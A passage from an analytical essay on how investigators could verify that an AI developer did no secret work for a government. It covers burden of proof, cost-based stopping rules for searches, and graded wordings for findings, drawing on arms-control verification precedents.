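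But an innocent party may be unable to prove its innocence. Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed its stockpiles, and the United States and its allies invaded partly over weapons Iraq did not have. A developer would face the same difficulty if its accuser demanded proof that no engineer had ever advised a spy agency. It may also be under a secrecy order, or hold an ordinary classified contract that it cannot disclose. And if an accusation alone obliged a developer to disprove it, rival companies and governments could impose large burdens on the developer without any evidence.

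The presumption of innocence can also protect the guilty. The Swiss police closed their investigation of Crypto AG for lack of proof, which was a reasonable decision about prosecution but left the company's customers exposed. The presumption applies to courts that are uncertain, but people outside them can act on a suspicion, so those customers did not need proof beyond a reasonable doubt to buy their machines elsewhere.

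A sensible compromise would divide the burden. The accuser would first have to make a specific allegation with some evidence, naming a project, a period or a type of work. This would discourage vague accusations and improve the search, as Microsoft's second review showed. The accused would then have to produce the records that an innocent party would normally have. The Mershon Center paper takes a similar view of treaties. Under its approach, a government could raise a suspicion without proof beyond a reasonable doubt and treat the other side's response as further evidence.

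An investigator could weigh missing records by asking how often an innocent party's records would also be missing. Suppose that 20% of innocent developers would have lost a certain contract file, compared with 60% of those hiding a collaboration. The file's absence then triples the odds of collaboration, raising a 20% probability to 43%. If instead a secrecy rule would keep the file from the investigator in 90% of innocent cases and 95% of guilty ones, its absence would raise the probability only to 21%. Similarly, an American judge may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of it.

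The state has a weaker claim to a presumption of innocence than the developer does, because the presumption exists largely to protect people from governments and because the state can often declassify the records that would settle the matter. If a company wants to answer an allegation and its government forbids it, an investigator should count the refusal more against the government's denial than against the company's. But if the government refuses all such requests, the refusal is only weak evidence of the alleged collaboration.

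### Deriving a stopping rule from the costs of error

An investigator also needs to know when the remaining probability is low enough to clear the parties. One way is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that missing a collaboration costs 50 times as much as a false accusation, and let x be the probability of a collaboration after the search. If a false accusation costs one unit, clearing the parties has an expected cost of 50x, and accusing them has an expected cost of 1−x. Clearing them is cheaper when

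50x < 1−x, or x < 1/51

which is about 2%. The 50 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these costs for AI. With any other ratio R, the threshold is 1/(R+1).

If the prior probability of collaboration is 20%, a fruitless search has to lower the odds from 1:4 to 1:50. If the search has an overall detection probability of q, finding nothing multiplies the odds by 1−q. So 1−q can be at most 4/50, or 8%, and q has to be at least 92%. Two independent searches that each have a 60% chance of detecting collaboration have an 84% chance together. If both find nothing, the probability of collaboration is still 3.8%, which is too high. With a third such search, the chance of detection rises to 94% and the remaining probability falls to 1.6%.

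For a prior p, the general requirement is

q ≥ 1 − (1−p)/(Rp)

The table shows how much the answer depends on the prior and the cost ratio.

| Prior probability | Missing it costs 10 times as much | 50 times as much | 500 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No search needed | No search needed | 80% |
| 5% | No search needed | 62% | 96% |
| 20% | 60% | 92% | 99.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 98% | 99.8% |

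At the 50-to-1 ratio, an investigator would need two independent searches that find nothing if the prior probability of collaboration is 5%, three if it is 20% and five if it is 50%, assuming each search has a 60% chance of detecting any collaboration that exists.

The entries that require no search show a weakness in the rule, since someone who thought collaboration very unlikely could clear the parties without looking. The Bush administration reasoned this way about the 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads. Woolf quotes Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld saying that the treaty needed no detailed verification measures because neither side had an interest in evading it. That may have been reasonable for a treaty, but telling the public that collaboration had been "ruled out" would be misleading if nobody had searched for it. "Ruled out" should require both a low final probability of collaboration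 and a minimum probability that the search would have detected it, so that readers who started out more suspicious also have a reason to change their minds.

The rule is much harder to satisfy when searches fail for the same reasons. With the earlier mix of crude and careful collaborations, an investigator would need six searches instead of three. If one collaboration in ten were undetectable, no number of searches would get the investigator below 2%.

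Investigators should not use this rule to decide when to accuse a company. Under it, they would accuse one that is 97% likely to be innocent, because missing a collaboration is so harmful. Legal punishment needs a separate standard. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. When the probability is between 2% and 91%, an investigator can neither clear the company nor treat it as guilty, and should say that the question is unresolved.

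This third option also affects the threshold for clearing a company. If leaving the question open harms an innocent company only a tenth as much as an accusation, and protects other people equally well, the ratio in the example becomes 500 to 1 and the threshold falls to about 0.2%. The one-tenth figure may be too low, since a company that remains under suspicion for years can lose a lot of business. A public inquiry might reasonably use a lower ratio than an intelligence service that can keep its doubts private.

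The rule also leaves out the cost of another search. Suppose that a false accusation would cost $10 million and a missed collaboration $500 million. The investigator could then justify clearing the parties once the probability of collaboration fell to about 2%. At that probability, another independent search with a 60% chance of detecting any collaboration would still avoid an expected loss of about $6 million, so it would be worth doing if it cost $1 million. An investigator who stops at the threshold should be able to explain why another search would be too expensive or too unlikely to detect collaboration.

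People who have to act on a finding may be tempted to change the standard of proof. Ford (2011), a former State Department verification official, recalls that American law required sanctions on foreign suppliers of certain missiles. President Clinton said in 1998 that such laws put great pressure on officials to "fudge an evaluation of the facts". During the 1990s the State Department maintained that there was too little evidence that China had sent M-11 missiles to Pakistan, although Pentagon and intelligence reports described the transfers. Arguments about the level of certainty required delayed a decision for several years. When the government admitted the transfers, the president waived the sanctions.

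A government that depends on a developer would face similar pressure, since admitting a secret project could force it to cancel contracts or prosecute its own officials. Investigators should therefore report a probability and let others decide how to act on it. They could also publish the result for several relative weightings of a false accusation and a missed collaboration, because the developer, its customers and a rival government will disagree about which mistake is worse.

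### Wording the result

Investigators could choose from a fixed set of phrases, each with its own conditions. The cut-offs below are illustrative, as are the 20% prior and 50-to-1 cost ratio they assume. "Size" means the threshold size the investigators set before they began.

| Wording | What it requires | If records are incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| "No search was made" | Nothing | The wording stays the same, even if nobody has any suspicions |
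| "We could not reach a conclusion" | An attempted search that met a refusal or lost access | List what the investigators asked for and did not receive |
| "We found nothing, but the search was weak" | A detection probability below 60% for the stated size | Describe the gaps and any reason to think the parties caused them |
| "The declaration appears accurate" | Checks on a random sample of declared items, with the sample size | Cover only the items that were available for sampling |
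| "Unlikely above this size for this period" | A detection probability of at least 60%, even on the investigators' lowest estimate | Reduce the estimate for each kind of project that only the missing records would reveal |
| "Ruled out above this size for this period" | At least 92% on the lowest estimate, using sources that would fail for different reasons | Allow it only if another source covers the gap; otherwise narrow the claim or use a weaker wording |

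"The declaration appears accurate" concerns correctness, so it can accompany any of the other results. Anyone using the last two phrases in the table would have to publish a detection probability, which the IAEA does not have to do for its broader conclusion.

Missing records can lower a result by a whole grade. Suppose a search would find 95% of collaborations if every record were available, but the developer's email from one department is gone. The investigators estimate that a fifth of collaborations would have left traces only there, so the detection probability falls to 0.8 × 95%, or 76%. If the search finds nothing, a 20% prior probability of collaboration then falls to 5.7% instead of 1.2%, and the investigators can say only that collaboration is "unlikely", not that it is "ruled out".

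Verifiers might also keep the stronger wording, "ruled out", by narrowing the claim. If the lost emails all date from 2024, verifiers could still rule out collaboration in 2025, provided that the other records for that year are good enough. If the emails would matter only for small projects, verifiers could raise the minimum project size that the claim covers. The narrower claim is useful only if the report states what it leaves out as prominently as the result, since readers will otherwise assume that "ruled out" covers everything they were worried about.

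One inquiry will usually need several wordings. A report on an imaginary developer might read:

> We rule out that the company did undeclared work for the defence ministry in 2025 that used more than 1,000 H100-equivalents for a month or longer. We estimate a 93% to 97% chance that our search would have found such work. Smaller projects are unlikely in the company's own data centres, where we could read the computing logs. We could not reach a conclusion about the ministry's classified network, because the ministry refused us access. We did not search for copies of the company's models held elsewhere.

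A reader who had put the chance of such a large project at 20% should now put it at 1.7% or less. One who started at 50% might still put it at 6.5%, and could reasonably say that the report had not ruled it out. This is a good reason to publish the detection probability along with the phrase "ruled out". The last sentence of the report may matter most to a reader worried about one copied model.

Investigators should choose the threshold size, the cost ratio and the wording for each result before they start, so that people who dislike the result can't change the standard afterwards. Daley describes how opponents of a full nuclear test ban used the real possibility that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. They emphasised the assumptions that made this easiest and insisted that any remaining possibility of it was reason enough to reject the ban,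 while supporters emphasised how hard it would be. He suggests that experts test such evasion methods against scenarios the parties agreed in advance, and publish their uncertainty even if some methods have to stay secret.

Parties that want an agreement may be tempted to make the opposite mistake and call a weak search strong. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) advises American officials to say openly if a treaty cannot be effectively verified, and notes that the United States can still pursue the treaty if it is in the national interest. A legislature could likewise approve a developer's contract after hearing that auditors "could not reach a conclusion" about secret work. It would be accepting a known risk, and could attach conditions such as another search within a year.
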